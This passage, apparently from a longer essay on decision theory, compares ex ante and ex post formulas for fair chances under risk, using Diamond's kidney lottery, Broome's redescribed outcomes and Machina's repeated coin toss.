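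In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) proposes a condition that rules this out. If two lotteries differ only in the risks one person faces, society should rank them as that person does. Mori assumes that people may care about each other's outcomes, but that nobody cares how their own luck is correlated with other people's. Under this assumption, a society that follows both expected utility theory and Mori's condition must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities for their own outcomes. Concern for others can affect only the weights. Such a sum depends only on each person's own lottery, so it assigns L2 and L3 the same value. An observer who obeys expected utility theory and prefers L3 must therefore sometimes overrule somebody about a risk that only that person faces. An egalitarian could answer that Ben's choice is not purely his own business, because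 it determines whether he and Anna end up equal.

Fleurbaey thinks we should give up the Pareto principle. He argues that someone who knew how the coin would land would look only at the actual outcome, and in L2 the observer already knows that one person will get 4 and the other 0. She doesn't know who will get which, but that doesn't matter to her. In his view, Anna and Ben, who each believe they have an even chance of getting 4, have "false hopes" or "wrong fears". This seems too harsh, because a person who believes she has an even chance is right about her chances. She can also know everything the observer knows about the overall pattern of results and still prefer the lottery with the higher average.

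He doesn't dismiss ex ante fairness entirely. If people learn about a lottery well before the draw, the loser has spent some time in hope, which counts as a benefit when judging how his life has gone. Delaying the draw makes the benefit larger. The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers had observed that it disappears if the prize arrives by post without explanation. The benefit of hope therefore gives the hospital a reason to announce its lottery, but no reason to hold one that Ben will never hear about.

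### Inequality before the draw

An ex ante formula reverses the order of the calculation. It first works out each person's expected utility and then measures the inequality between those numbers. L1 gives Anna and Ben expected utilities of (4, 0), while L2 and L3 both give (2, 2). With the same square-root function as before, the scores are:

- L1: e(4, 0) = 1
- L2: e(2, 2) = 2
- L3: e(2, 2) = 2

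This agrees with Diamond. It also satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, since e rises whenever either person's expected utility rises. But for that reason it can't count the equal results in L3 as an improvement.

The formula violates state dominance even when one option's outcome is better in every state. It gives a gift of 5 to Anna a score of 1.25, which ranks the gift below L2. Yet the gift would turn out better whichever way the coin landed, because (5, 0) is better than (4, 0) and, to an impartial observer, also better than (0, 4).

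Mongin and Pivato report that Grant and colleagues replied to Harsanyi by allowing an impartial observer to prefer uncertainty about outcomes to uncertainty about who she is, and in 2010 derived formulas of this type from that reply. Mongin and Pivato know of no comparable derivation for Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums.

The choice between ex ante and ex post formulas matters in practice. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people are far more willing to rescue identified victims than to pay for prevention, even when prevention would save more lives on average. Fleurbaey sees this largely as another clash between the two approaches. Ex ante, a rescue has the advantage of narrowing the gap between the victims' prospects and everyone else's, while someone who judges by results will want to minimize deaths. Mongin and Pivato describe a similar conclusion by Adler and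 Sanchirico, that the ex post approach typically leads to more spending than the ex ante approach on preventing disasters such as terrorist attacks, which threaten everybody slightly and harm a few people severely.

### Combining the two

An observer who wants the full ranking, with L3 above L2 and L2 above L1, can average the ex ante and ex post scores. With equal weights this gives

- L1: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1
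- L2: ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5
- L3: ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2

Saito's formula, which Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues tested on their dictators, has this general form. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed another kind of combination in 1997. In their method, the observer has several sets of weights, each of which assigns a weight to every person in every state. She calculates a lottery's weighted average under each set and uses the lowest average.

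Mongin and Pivato illustrate this with four sets of weights, two that put 70 percent on Anna and two that put 70 percent on Ben. The sets also divide each person's weight unevenly between heads and tails. L1 does worst under the sets that favour Ben, where Anna's 4 has a weight of only 30 percent, for a score of 1.2. In L2, the least favourable sets give the two winning positions weights of 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 1.6. In L3, both people win on heads, and every set gives heads a total weight of one half, so the score is 2. The order is the same as with the average. It is not clear how an observer should choose the sets of weights, or what they represent.

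According to Mongin and Pivato, Fleurbaey later objected that an average of the two approaches can have the faults of both. The half-half average has faults of both kinds. It ranks L2, at 1.5, above a gift of 5 to Anna, at 1.25, although the gift turns out better on heads and on tails. It also ranks the coin toss between (25, 64) and (64, 25), at 43.375, above the one between (9, 81) and (81, 9), at 40.5, although Anna and Ben both prefer the second.

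This does not give someone who finds the full ranking of the three lotteries convincing a good reason to return to one of the pure formulas, because that ranking already breaks both principles. But breaking a principle over a tie is less serious than choosing something that everyone involved thinks is worse for them. The weight of one half is also arbitrary, since no one has given a convincing argument for any particular figure. A higher weight on the ex post score would make conflicts with dominance rarer and conflicts with people's own preferences more common.

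### The quadratic formula

Epstein and Segal take the ex ante side and try to derive a formula from principles, as Harsanyi did. They keep the Pareto principle, continuity, and expected utility for individuals. In place of independence for the observer, they assume two conditions about lotteries that are equally good overall:

- *Randomization preference.* This is the axiom behind their replies to Harsanyi: if people disagree about which lottery they prefer, an even mixture is better than either.
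- *Mixture symmetry.* Swapping the probabilities in a mixture of the two makes no difference. For example, a mixture with probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓ is exactly as good as one with ⅓ and ⅔.

Independence makes all mixtures of two equally good options equally good, so it implies mixture symmetry but contradicts randomization preference. Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by appealing to the balance of claims. If the observer thinks that giving the kidney to Anna is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, their claims balance, and preferring two-to-one odds in Anna's favour to the same odds in Ben's favour would show a bias.

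Their theorem is that these conditions hold if and only if some function W of people's expected utilities represents the observer's ranking, where W is

- quadratic, meaning that it contains only multiples of the utilities, their squares and their products in pairs
- strictly increasing
- strictly quasi-concave, meaning that the midpoint between two different but equally good sets of utilities is better than either.

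One such function is the total minus a penalty for inequality:

W = u₁ + u₂ − (u₁ − u₂)²/16.

For L1 this gives 4 − 1 = 3, and for L2 and L3 it gives 4. If Anna gets the 4 with probability a and Ben gets it otherwise, the formula becomes 4 − 4(a − ½)². A 90:10 lottery scores 3.36 and a 2:1 lottery scores about 3.89, whichever person is favoured.

The formula also answers the question about unequal gains. Suppose Anna would gain 4 and Ben would gain less. The coin toss is better than the gift to Anna as long as Ben would gain more than about 2.1. If he would gain exactly half as much as she would, the gift is slightly better. (The function has to stay within a limited range, because if Anna were more than 8 ahead of Ben, making her even better off would lower W.)

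One direction of the proof is a short calculation. Let x and y be two sets of expected utilities. For any quadratic W,

W(αx + (1 − α)y) − W((1 − α)x + αy) = (2α − 1)[W(x) − W(y)].

If x and y are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, which is mixture symmetry. Randomization preference follows directly from strict quasi-concavity.

The other direction starts from the Pareto principle, which ensures that the ranking depends only on people's expected utilities. The ranking can therefore be represented by a function W of those utilities, and the proof has to establish the shape of W. Mixture symmetry implies that along a straight line between any two equally good points, the values of W are symmetrical about the midpoint. Quadratic functions have this property because they trace a parabola along every straight line. The hard part is to show that the only other functions with this property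 are those that rank everything in the same order as a quadratic. Epstein and Segal take this step from earlier work they did with Soo Hong Chew.

It is unclear how much weight to give mixture symmetry, which the square-root formula violates. The formula gives (4, 0) and (1, 1) the same score of 1, but a lottery with a ¾ chance of (4, 0) and a ¼ chance of (1, 1) scores 1.33, and swapping the two chances lowers the score to 1.20. It is hard to call this a bias towards Anna, because the outcome that favours her also has a larger total, while the other is equal.

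The argument from balanced claims may also prove too much. If three lotteries are equally good, it might seem that we can swap the probabilities of any two of them. Epstein and Segal point out that this would make randomization worthless. Suppose the first lottery gives the kidney to Anna and the other two both give it to Ben. Swapping the first two probabilities can then change Anna's overall chance to any figure, so a fair toss is no better than giving the kidney to one of them outright. Epstein and Segal reply that a third lottery destroys the symmetry between the other two. That is true when two of the three favour the same person, but it shows that balanced claims were never a sufficient reason for swapping probabilities.

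Diamond's supporters don't need mixture symmetry. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that any strictly quasi-concave function of people's expected utilities can express a concern for fair chances, and their second condition, mixture symmetry, only narrows the choice of function.

They also describe a simple family of quadratic formulas that treat everyone alike. For two people it is

A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

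where A is at least 0 and less than 1. L1 scores 16A, while L2 and L3 score 8 + 8A. As A approaches 1, the formula approaches the square of the total, which ranks lotteries exactly as Harsanyi does. Lower values of A penalize unequal prospects more heavily. When A is 0, only the product of the two utilities is left.

### Multiplying people's prospects

That product is also the basis of what the mathematician Scott Garrabrant calls geometric rationality. A ranking of lotteries is geometrically rational if there are utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ, each with values between 0 and 1, and weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high a value of

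E[U₁]^w₁ × … × E[Uₙ]^wₙ.

This is the weighted geometric mean of the expected utilities. If one function has all the weight, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, so geometric rationality is a weaker requirement than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The functions can represent different people, such as the married couple in Garrabrant's example, or one person's competing desires.

With equal weights, L1 scores √(4 × 0) = 0, while L2 and L3 each score √(2 × 2) = 2. These scores use the original scale from 0 to 4 because dividing by 4 doesn't affect the order.

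The formula is attractive partly because it doesn't require us to compare Anna's units of utility with Ben's. If we multiply all of Anna's utilities by ten, every option's score rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. In Harsanyi's sum, the same change would make Anna count for ten times as much.

The advantage of the fair toss, however, depends heavily on the zero point. If both people start from 100 instead of 0, L1 scores about 101.98 and L2 scores 102, so the advantage nearly disappears. One way to set the zero point comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties maximize the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. The observer must then rule out any option that leaves people worse off than they would be without an agreement, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number.

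For the hospital, the natural baseline on this approach is that neither patient gets the kidney. If Anna's chance of getting it is a, the product of the expected gains is a(1 − a) times a constant. This product is highest when a is one half, however much or little each patient would gain. The approach therefore implies that the hospital should toss a fair coin even if only Anna's life is at stake. This result is unacceptable, and it follows directly from not comparing the sizes of the patients' gains.

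Setting the zero point at death for both patients avoids this problem. Anna is then at 0 without the kidney, Ben is at 0.99 without it, and both are at 1 with it, so the product is highest when Anna gets the kidney for certain. But this requires judging how far each patient is from death on a common scale, and the formula seemed to make that kind of comparison unnecessary.

For two people with equal weights, the geometric mean ranks lotteries the same way as Epstein and Segal's family does when A is 0. With three people the two theories differ, because the product of three utilities is not quadratic. For example, the utilities (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) have the same product, 4. A ¾ chance of (1, 2, 2) and a ¼ chance of (4, 1, 1) gives 1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75, or about 5.36. Swapping the chances gives 3.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 5.08, so mixture symmetry fails.

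### Chances as goods in themselves

All the ex ante formulas so far assume that a half chance of the kidney is worth exactly half as much to a patient as the kidney. The philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson drop this assumption. In their theory of chance-sensitive utility, people can value chances as well as outcomes, so having a chance at the kidney can be good for Ben even if he loses. The value of an outcome may also depend on the lottery that produced it.

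A general result shows what any ex ante theory needs to agree with Diamond. Suppose the observer respects the ex ante Pareto principle, and Anna and Ben have the same attitude to risk. Let c be their certainty equivalent for the coin toss, the guaranteed level that each would find as good as an even chance of 4 or 0. Let e be the observer's equality equivalent for the gift, the level that would be as good as (4, 0) if both had it. By the Pareto principle, the toss is as good as (c, c), and by definition the gift is as good as (e, e). More for both is better, so the toss is better than the gift exactly when e is lower than c.

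So the condition that applied to risk-weighted patients, that the observer must dislike inequality more than they dislike risk, holds for any attitude to risk they share. Here are some combinations:

| How the observer judges outcomes | How the patients value risk | e | c | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds utilities | Expected utility | 2 | 2 | Equally good |
| Adds square roots | Expected utility | 1 | 2 | Toss |
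| Adds utilities | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 2 | 1 | Gift |
| Adds square roots | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1 | 1 | Equally good |
| Adds utilities | A half chance of 4 is worth 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Toss |

If the patients differ in their attitudes to risk, the toss is better when e is below the lowest of their certainty equivalents, and the gift is better when e is above the highest. When e is between the two, the better option depends on how the observer combines people's prospects.

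The last row of the table uses chance-sensitive utility, under which a half chance is worth more than half the prize. The values of people's prospects add up to 4 for L1 and 5 for both L2 and L3, so even a utilitarian observer with no special concern for equality should toss the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson have an independent reason for this view of chances. Many people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. The overall probability of winning is one half either way, but the first urn gives a definite half chance, while the second gives a chance of either 1 or 0. If a half chance of the prize is worth 2.5 and the prize itself is worth 4, the first urn is worth 2.5 and the second is worth 2, the average of 4 and 0. Valuing a half chance at more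 than half the value of the prize therefore explains the preferences for both the known urn and the fair toss.

The explanation works only if having a chance is good for a person. One kidney goes to one patient whether or not the hospital tosses a coin, yet on this explanation the toss adds a unit of value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance is good for a person whether or not she cares about it. The theory then doesn't depend on what Ben wants, but it gets less support from evidence about how people bet, which shows only what they want.

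A problem also arises when people value chances differently. Suppose Ben values a chance p of the kidney at 4p, as in expected utility theory, and Anna values it at 4√p. A fair toss produces a total value of about 4.83. Giving Anna a ¼ chance and Ben a ¾ chance produces 5, so the utilitarian observer should bias the coin against Anna. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that biased lotteries can be better, but add that the hospital will seldom have the information to design one. However, Diamond thought Anna and Ben should get equal chances because they have equal claims, and getting more value from a small chance does not weaken Anna's claim. An observer who also cares about equality between people's prospects can prefer the fair toss, but then the value of chances is only part of the explanation.

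### Attempts to keep expected utility

Even a milder version of independence is unlikely to leave room for fair chances, because of an impossibility result that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 2012. As Ismail and Peeters describe it, the result needs only two equally likely states, as in a coin flip, for even a weak form of independence to conflict with ex ante fairness. The three lotteries help show why, since betweenness for even mixtures is enough to make L1 and L2 equally good.

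Ismail and Peeters argue that the conflict is not inevitable. In their example, Alice's private dislike of tossing coins exactly offsets her concern for equal expected payoffs.

Their theorem identifies when this can happen, using Alice's social utility, which is the difference that another person's involvement makes to her utility. If her utility with the other person involved satisfies expected utility theory, then her utility when she plays alone also satisfies it if and only if her social utility is linear in each side's probabilities. This follows because the difference between two weighted averages with the same weights is itself a weighted average. A preference for equal expected payoffs isn't linear in this way, so under the same assumption Alice's private choices must violate the theory.

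This is only a limited reconciliation, because Alice's overall ranking satisfies independence. If two options are equally good to her overall, a coin toss between them is no better than either. She has a reason to favour fair chances, but it never shows in her overall preferences. If her concern for fairness were slightly stronger and all else stayed the same, her choices would violate independence again. The result also has little bearing on Diamond's doctor, who has no personal stake and so no selfish dislike of the toss to offset Ben's claim to a chance. If she prefers L2 to L1 on balance, she violates independence.

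The table below gives each formula's scores for the three lotteries and the principles it satisfies. It describes outcomes only by how well off Anna and Ben end up. For chance-sensitive utility, a person's prospects include the value of her chances.

| Formula | L1, L2, L3 | Independence | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's total | 4, 4, 4 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
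| Fleurbaey's expected equal equivalent | 1, 1, 2 | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
| Equal equivalent of expected utilities | 1, 2, 2 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| Half-half average of the previous two | 1, 1.5, 2 | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Epstein and Segal's quadratic | 3, 4, 4 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| Geometric mean of expected utilities | 0, 2, 2 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| Total of chance-sensitive utilities | 4, 5, 5 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |

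## Whether fairness can be written into the description of outcomes

If an outcome is fully described by how well off Anna and Ben end up, every formula that favours the toss over the gift breaks independence. Broome thinks this description leaves out whether Ben had a chance at the kidney. In *Uncertainty and fairness* (1984) and later in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), he treated Ben going without a kidney because he lost a fair draw as a different outcome from Ben going without because the doctor simply gave it to Anna. On this view, a doctor who prefers the coin toss violates no axiom.

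### Diamond's table with new outcomes

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Anna | Anna has it, Ben had no chance | Anna has it, Ben had no chance |
| Toss the coin | Anna has it, both had an equal chance | Ben has it, both had an equal chance |

Suppose each outcome of the toss has utility 1, giving the kidney directly to either patient has utility 0.9, and wasting it has utility 0. The toss then has an expected utility of 1. With these utilities, the doctor would be indifferent between giving Anna the kidney directly and holding a fair toss with a 10 percent risk that the kidney spoils in the meantime.

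The argument against Diamond relied on mixing each of two equally good outcomes with a gift to Anna. Direct gifts to Anna and to Ben are still equally good, and independence still applies to mixtures of them. But the coin toss is not one of those mixtures, because neither of its outcomes is a direct gift.

State dominance also holds, since the toss is now better whether the coin lands heads or tails. It holds even in the difficult case where Anna would live one day longer with the kidney than Ben, provided that fairness is worth more than a day of life.

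Harsanyi's sum of utilities can account for unfairness only if unfairness is bad for someone. Broome holds that it is bad for the person treated unfairly. On that view, Ben's utility is 0 if he loses a toss and −0.1 if the doctor passes him over, so the total is 1 for the toss and 0.9 for the gift. A utilitarian can therefore favour the toss. If unfairness is bad but not bad for anyone, the total leaves it out. By Harsanyi's theorem, a doctor who still counts it and obeys independence must then violate the Pareto principle.

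Expected utility theory requires complete descriptions of outcomes, which is a reason to change them after seeing the counterexample, though this may look like cheating. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, point out that outcomes in Savage's theory must specify everything that matters to the agent, which real people seldom manage. If the doctor cares about fairness, a table of outcomes that mentions only kidneys is incomplete.

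In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson rewrite Diamond's table to list each person's chances instead of the results. The toss then has the entry (½, ½) under both heads and tails, and the gift has (1, 0) under both. They leave open whether to include chances in the outcomes or to give up state dominance.

### Karni's procedures

In *Social welfare functions and fairness* (1996), the economist Edi Karni traces the problem to Harsanyi's choice of what to rank. He defines a social state as a complete description of everyone's situation. "Anna has the kidney" is incomplete because it omits the procedure for allocating the kidney, such as the hospital tossing a fair coin. His social states are therefore allocation procedures, which need not be lotteries, since people could also compete for a good or fight over it. Risk enters through separate lotteries that select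 which procedure to use.

Harsanyi's axioms apply only at that upper level. Social value is still a weighted sum of individual utilities, but a person's utility for a procedure no longer has to be proportional to the chance it gives her. In Karni's example, a procedure that gives Anna the kidney with probability a has utility √a for her and √(1 − a) for Ben. With equal weights, the total is 1 if either patient is certain to get it, about 1.26 at odds of 90:10, and about 1.41 for a fair toss, which is the maximum. The square roots make the fair toss best, as the extra value of a half chance does in chance-sensitive utility. Karni interprets them as Anna's and Ben's own sense of fairness. He objects that Epstein and Segal put all concern for fairness into the observer's ranking, as if self-interested people had no moral values of their own.

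This requires Karni to give up Reduction, the principle that only the final probabilities matter. The fair toss gives each patient a half chance, and so does a lottery that selects either "give it to Anna" or "give it to Ben" with equal probability. But the selection lottery is worth ½ to each patient, the average of 1 and 0, while the toss is worth about 0.71.

Karni defends the difference by imagining people choosing behind a "veil of amnesia". They know they will later remember which procedure society uses but forget the lottery that selected it. If the lottery selects "give it to Anna", Ben will later see only an arbitrary rule that favours her.

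He also borrows a domestic example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children. She can toss a coin in front of them, or toss it in another room and announce the result. Karni finds it conceivable that she would prefer to toss it in front of them, and most parents would agree. Both tosses give each child the same chance, but the public one also proves that nobody cheated. Karni's model, applied in this way, makes a private toss no better than picking a child, so it can't explain why Ben's chance would matter if nobody ever found out how the doctor had decided. Broome's version can, because having had a chance is a fact about Ben whether or not he knows it.

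### If every difference counts

Redescribing outcomes removes apparent violations of axioms suspiciously easily. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. His preferences seem to form a cycle, which violates transitivity. But the cycle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

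Redescribing outcomes can remove any cycle of preferences. The person in the money pump who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can say that getting A instead of B is a different outcome from getting A instead of C. Independence can be protected in the same way. If each outcome is labelled with the option it came from, no two options share an outcome, so no pattern of choices can violate the axiom. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines attempts to rescue the axioms in this way and credits Broome himself with pointing out that they can make the axioms vacuous.

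Broome restricts the permitted descriptions by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Ben had a chance plausibly passes this test, but whether the doctor tossed a silver coin or a copper one doesn't. A doctor who values a toss only when the coin is silver therefore can't make her preferences satisfy independence by including the metal in the description of the outcomes.

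This gives the axioms some content again, but only if we first judge which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists had hoped to avoid such judgements. They associate David Hume with the view that people may want whatever they like as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome argues that this view fails because, if reason places no limits on what people want, they may distinguish outcomes however they please, and then even transitivity does not constrain their preferences.

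*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the Humean view against this argument. It argues that standard decision theory takes for granted a representation of the problem that already captures what is relevant to the agent. If Maurice really minds being a coward, his preferences aren't circular, and if he doesn't, he can't use cowardice as an excuse. This seems right about what the axioms mean, but it makes them hard to apply to other people, because someone who sees only Maurice's choices can't tell whether he minds being a coward.

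Under Broome's restriction, whether Ben's chance belongs in the outcome depends on whether it is rational to prefer that Anna gets the kidney after a toss rather than without one. Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about this. If the preference is rational, redescribing the outcomes makes it consistent with independence. If it isn't, the mistake is to value something worthless, and independence plays no part in showing that it is worthless. Harsanyi therefore can't appeal to independence to reject the toss, and Diamond's example is not an argument against the axiom.

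### Prizes that no lottery can offer

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that any outcomes can be combined with any probabilities, including probability 1. So there must be a sure option whose outcome is that Anna has the kidney after a draw Ben could have won. But if Anna is sure to get it, Ben can't win. There must also be an even lottery between "Anna has it, Ben had no chance" and "Ben has it, Anna had no chance", but any such lottery would give both a chance.

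One might reply that a sure outcome can include a draw that has already taken place. After the coin has landed heads, the doctor can give Anna, with certainty, a kidney that she won fairly. This makes sense of the sure option but not of the even lottery, because the draw that decides between the lottery's two outcomes makes both of their descriptions false.

Expected utility theory has always involved some strange gambles. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a coin toss in which the prize for heads is fine weather tomorrow. A coin can't control the weather, but we can at least imagine a world in which it does, whereas we can't imagine a draw that Ben had no chance of winning and yet won half the time.

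Without the impossible lotteries, the theorem no longer determines all the utilities. In a fair draw between two patients, a fair win for Anna always comes with an equal chance of a fair win for Ben. The doctor's choices among such draws therefore reveal only the average of the two utilities, so values of 1.2 and 0.8 would fit those choices as well as 1 and 1. Impartiality is a good reason to choose equal values, but it has to be assumed separately from the theorem.

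Broome's 1990 article presents a version of the theory that needs no impossible gambles. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. People rank propositions, such as "Anna wins the toss", and combine them with "or" instead of by inventing lotteries. If A₁ and A₂ can't both be true, then

U(A₁ or A₂) = [P(A₁)U(A₁) + P(A₂)U(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)],

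where P is the probability that the person actually gives to each proposition. Tossing the coin amounts to "Anna wins the toss or Ben wins it", which has utility 1 because both parts do. Nobody has to consider a toss that Anna was sure to win.

This theory replaces independence with an averaging axiom, under which "A or B" ranks between A and B whenever A is better than B. This resembles betweenness but is much weaker than independence, because it does not allow prospects to be combined with arbitrary probabilities. The doctor can satisfy the axiom and still prefer the toss to a gift, since the toss and the gift are separate propositions.

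The new theory gives utilitarians less support, because Broome proves Harsanyi's theorem within it only by adding very stringent assumptions. The theory also has no separate class of outcomes. Broome illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had used as an example of an outcome. How good the swim is depends on the chance of getting cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. Under Bolker's axioms, every proposition can be divided further in this way, so no description is complete.

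### Chances inside chances

More trouble comes from combining lotteries whose outcomes already mention chances. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, argues that classical decision theory captures ordinary intuitions about fair chances poorly, because those intuitions concern how the value of what happens depends on what could have happened. A small example shows how the difficulty arises. Keep the earlier values, so that a fair toss is worth 1 and a direct gift to either patient 0.9, and suppose that

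- the hospital can use a lottery to choose between any two options
- only the final probabilities matter (Reduction)
- the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts (independence).

Suppose the hospital now tosses a coin to choose between a direct gift to Anna and a direct gift to Ben. By independence, this lottery is worth 0.9, the average of 0.9 and 0.9. But it is the same as the fair toss by Reduction, and the fair toss is worth 1, so the two principles can't both hold with these values.

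Broome's supporters will answer that the gifts are no longer direct once a coin has chosen between them. That is correct, but it affects how much the axiom can rule out. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin to decide whether to give Anna the kidney outright or toss a second coin for it. Anna has a 75 percent chance and Ben 25 percent. Ben had a chance, but not an equal one, so the procedure needs outcomes of its own, such as "Anna has it, Ben had a quarter chance". Independence doesn't connect the utility of this new outcome with the utilities of the old ones, so it could be 0.95, which seems sensible, or 0.3, or 7. If every change in the odds creates new outcomes, no two procedures with different odds share an outcome, and independence places no limits on how the hospital ranks them.

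Karni avoids the contradiction by giving up Reduction, and Bolker and Jeffrey avoid it by not allowing arbitrary mixtures. Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory with propositions about what would have happened. "Anna gets the kidney on heads, and Ben would have got it on tails" can then be better than "Anna gets the kidney on heads, and would have got it on tails too". These propositions describe Diamond's preference more explicitly than Broome's outcomes do, because they state what the value of Anna's win depends on, which Broome's outcomes leave implicit in a label.

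The economist Paul Samuelson argued for independence in 1952 by saying that heads and tails can't both come up, so what would happen on one shouldn't "contaminate" a choice about the other. Broome similarly asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this supports what they call ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters, but not independence. Independence is the claim that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails, and neither claim implies the other. They prove that expected utility theory requires both claims, and that within Jeffrey's theory the two together imply it. They think it unreasonable to demand either of everyone, so they conclude that a rational person need not maximize expected utility.

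Broome's view and Bradley and Stefánsson's view can both permit the doctor to toss the coin. They disagree about whether her choice conforms to expected utility theory or is an exception to it, and that depends largely on whether "Ben had a chance" is a fact about what happened or about what did not happen.

### Regret in place of unfairness

Bradley and Stefánsson see the Allais choices as another case in which the value of what happens depends on what could have happened. If someone takes an exciting but insecure job and loses it, the thought of the safe job she turned down makes unemployment worse. Similarly, if Plan B saves nobody, the coordinator knows that Plan A would have saved 100 people, whereas if Plan D saves nobody, she can tell herself that Plan C would probably have failed too. So perhaps "nobody saved, with regret" is a different outcome from "nobody saved", and her choice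 of A and D satisfies independence.

For the rescue, the numbers are against this. Count each 100 lives as 1 unit, and let regret make saving nobody worse by R units. Plan A is better than Plan B only if

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 − 0.01R < 1,

which means that R must be more than 39. The coordinator's regret would have to be as bad as the loss of 3,900 lives, in a flood that threatens 500.

Whether regret explains her choices also depends on what she learns afterwards. On ticket 1, Plan C would have saved 100 people, just as Plan A would. If she learns which ticket came up, she has as much to regret on ticket 1 under D as under B, and her choices still violate independence. If she learns only that D failed, there is a 1 in 90 chance that C would have succeeded. Suppose her regret is proportional to that chance. Her expected regret under D is then 0.90 × R/90 = 0.01R, the same as under B, so her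 choices still violate independence. Regret explains both choices only if a 1 in 90 chance of having chosen wrongly causes less than a ninetieth of the regret she would feel if she were certain of it.

Disappointment fits the pattern more easily because it depends on how high her hopes were, and B fails after a 99 percent chance of saving someone, while D fails after only a 10 percent chance. But *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), citing a 1998 argument by Weber, holds that neither regret nor disappointment removes the violation. It adds that someone who cares only about the money in the outcomes might still make the Allais choices. Redescribing the outcomes would not remove her violation, because they contain nothing else she cares about. The same is true of a doctor who prefers the toss but cares only about who gets the kidney.

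Regret does pass Broome's test. It is unpleasant, so it is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it, and someone choosing a job for herself is entitled to take that into account. But if a coordinator choosing for 500 other people could take a pill that prevented regret, she would have no reason left to prefer A. Ben would still have his complaint whoever took the pill, because it is about how the doctor treated him and not about how anyone feels. So in choices made for others, there is a much stronger case for including unfairness in the description of the outcome than for including the chooser's regret.

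Some versions of the rescue give someone a comparable complaint. If Plan A would save 100 people whose names are known, choosing B takes away their safety, and any of them who die on ticket 1 can object. "These people died after the coordinator gave up their certain rescue" is a reasonable description of an outcome. When nobody knows whom A would save, each of the 500 has a better chance under B, and it is hard to say whom the coordinator would wrong by choosing B.

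### Fixing the descriptions in advance

Broome has shown that a doctor can prefer the toss and still maximize expected utility, so her preference alone doesn't prove that she is irrational or that independence is false. His critics have shown that this means little if she may choose the descriptions of outcomes to suit her preferences. The two points are compatible, and which matters more in practice depends on when the descriptions are chosen.

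Suppose the doctor says beforehand that she cares only about how much the recipient gains from the kidney and whether both patients had an equal chance. Her indifference about the 10 percent risk of spoilage sets the penalty for unfairness at 0.1. If Anna's gain is 1 and Ben's is b, the toss is worth (1 + b)/2 and giving Anna the kidney is worth 0.9, so she should toss when b is more than 0.8 and give Anna the kidney when it is less. Her choices could contradict this prediction. If she tosses the coin when b is 0.6 but refuses to when b is 0.9, no single penalty fits both choices, and she has violated the axioms by her own account of what matters. If she may add afterwards that unfairness is worse when the other patient has less to gain, her choices fit the axioms again, but additions like this could make any choices fit. A designer who lets an agent's state record that a lottery took place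 faces the same decision about what to include in the description of an outcome.

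## What a fairness-sensitive agent does after the lottery is drawn

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) moved Diamond's problem from the hospital to a family. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. She tosses, with heads for Abigail and tails for Benjamin, and the coin lands heads.

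Benjamin asks for another toss. His mother still has one treat and two children with equal claims, and a minute ago she thought a toss was better than giving the treat to Abigail. If she considers only what can still happen, she should toss again, because she has the same three options as before. Whoever loses that toss can make the same request, and so on without end.

Suppose the treat is an ice cream, and 2 percent of what is left melts during each toss. As in the kidney example, a fair toss is worth 1 and a direct gift 0.9. Another toss always looks better than a direct gift, because melting only reduces the value of the toss to 0.98. After 35 tosses, more than half of the ice cream has melted and neither child has had any.

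Most parents would tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. In *Buy-in Before Randomization* (2022), a parent describes children who think a coin toss is a fair way to decide whose hair gets washed first, until one of them loses and objects. The parent now tosses the coin only after both children have agreed to accept the result.

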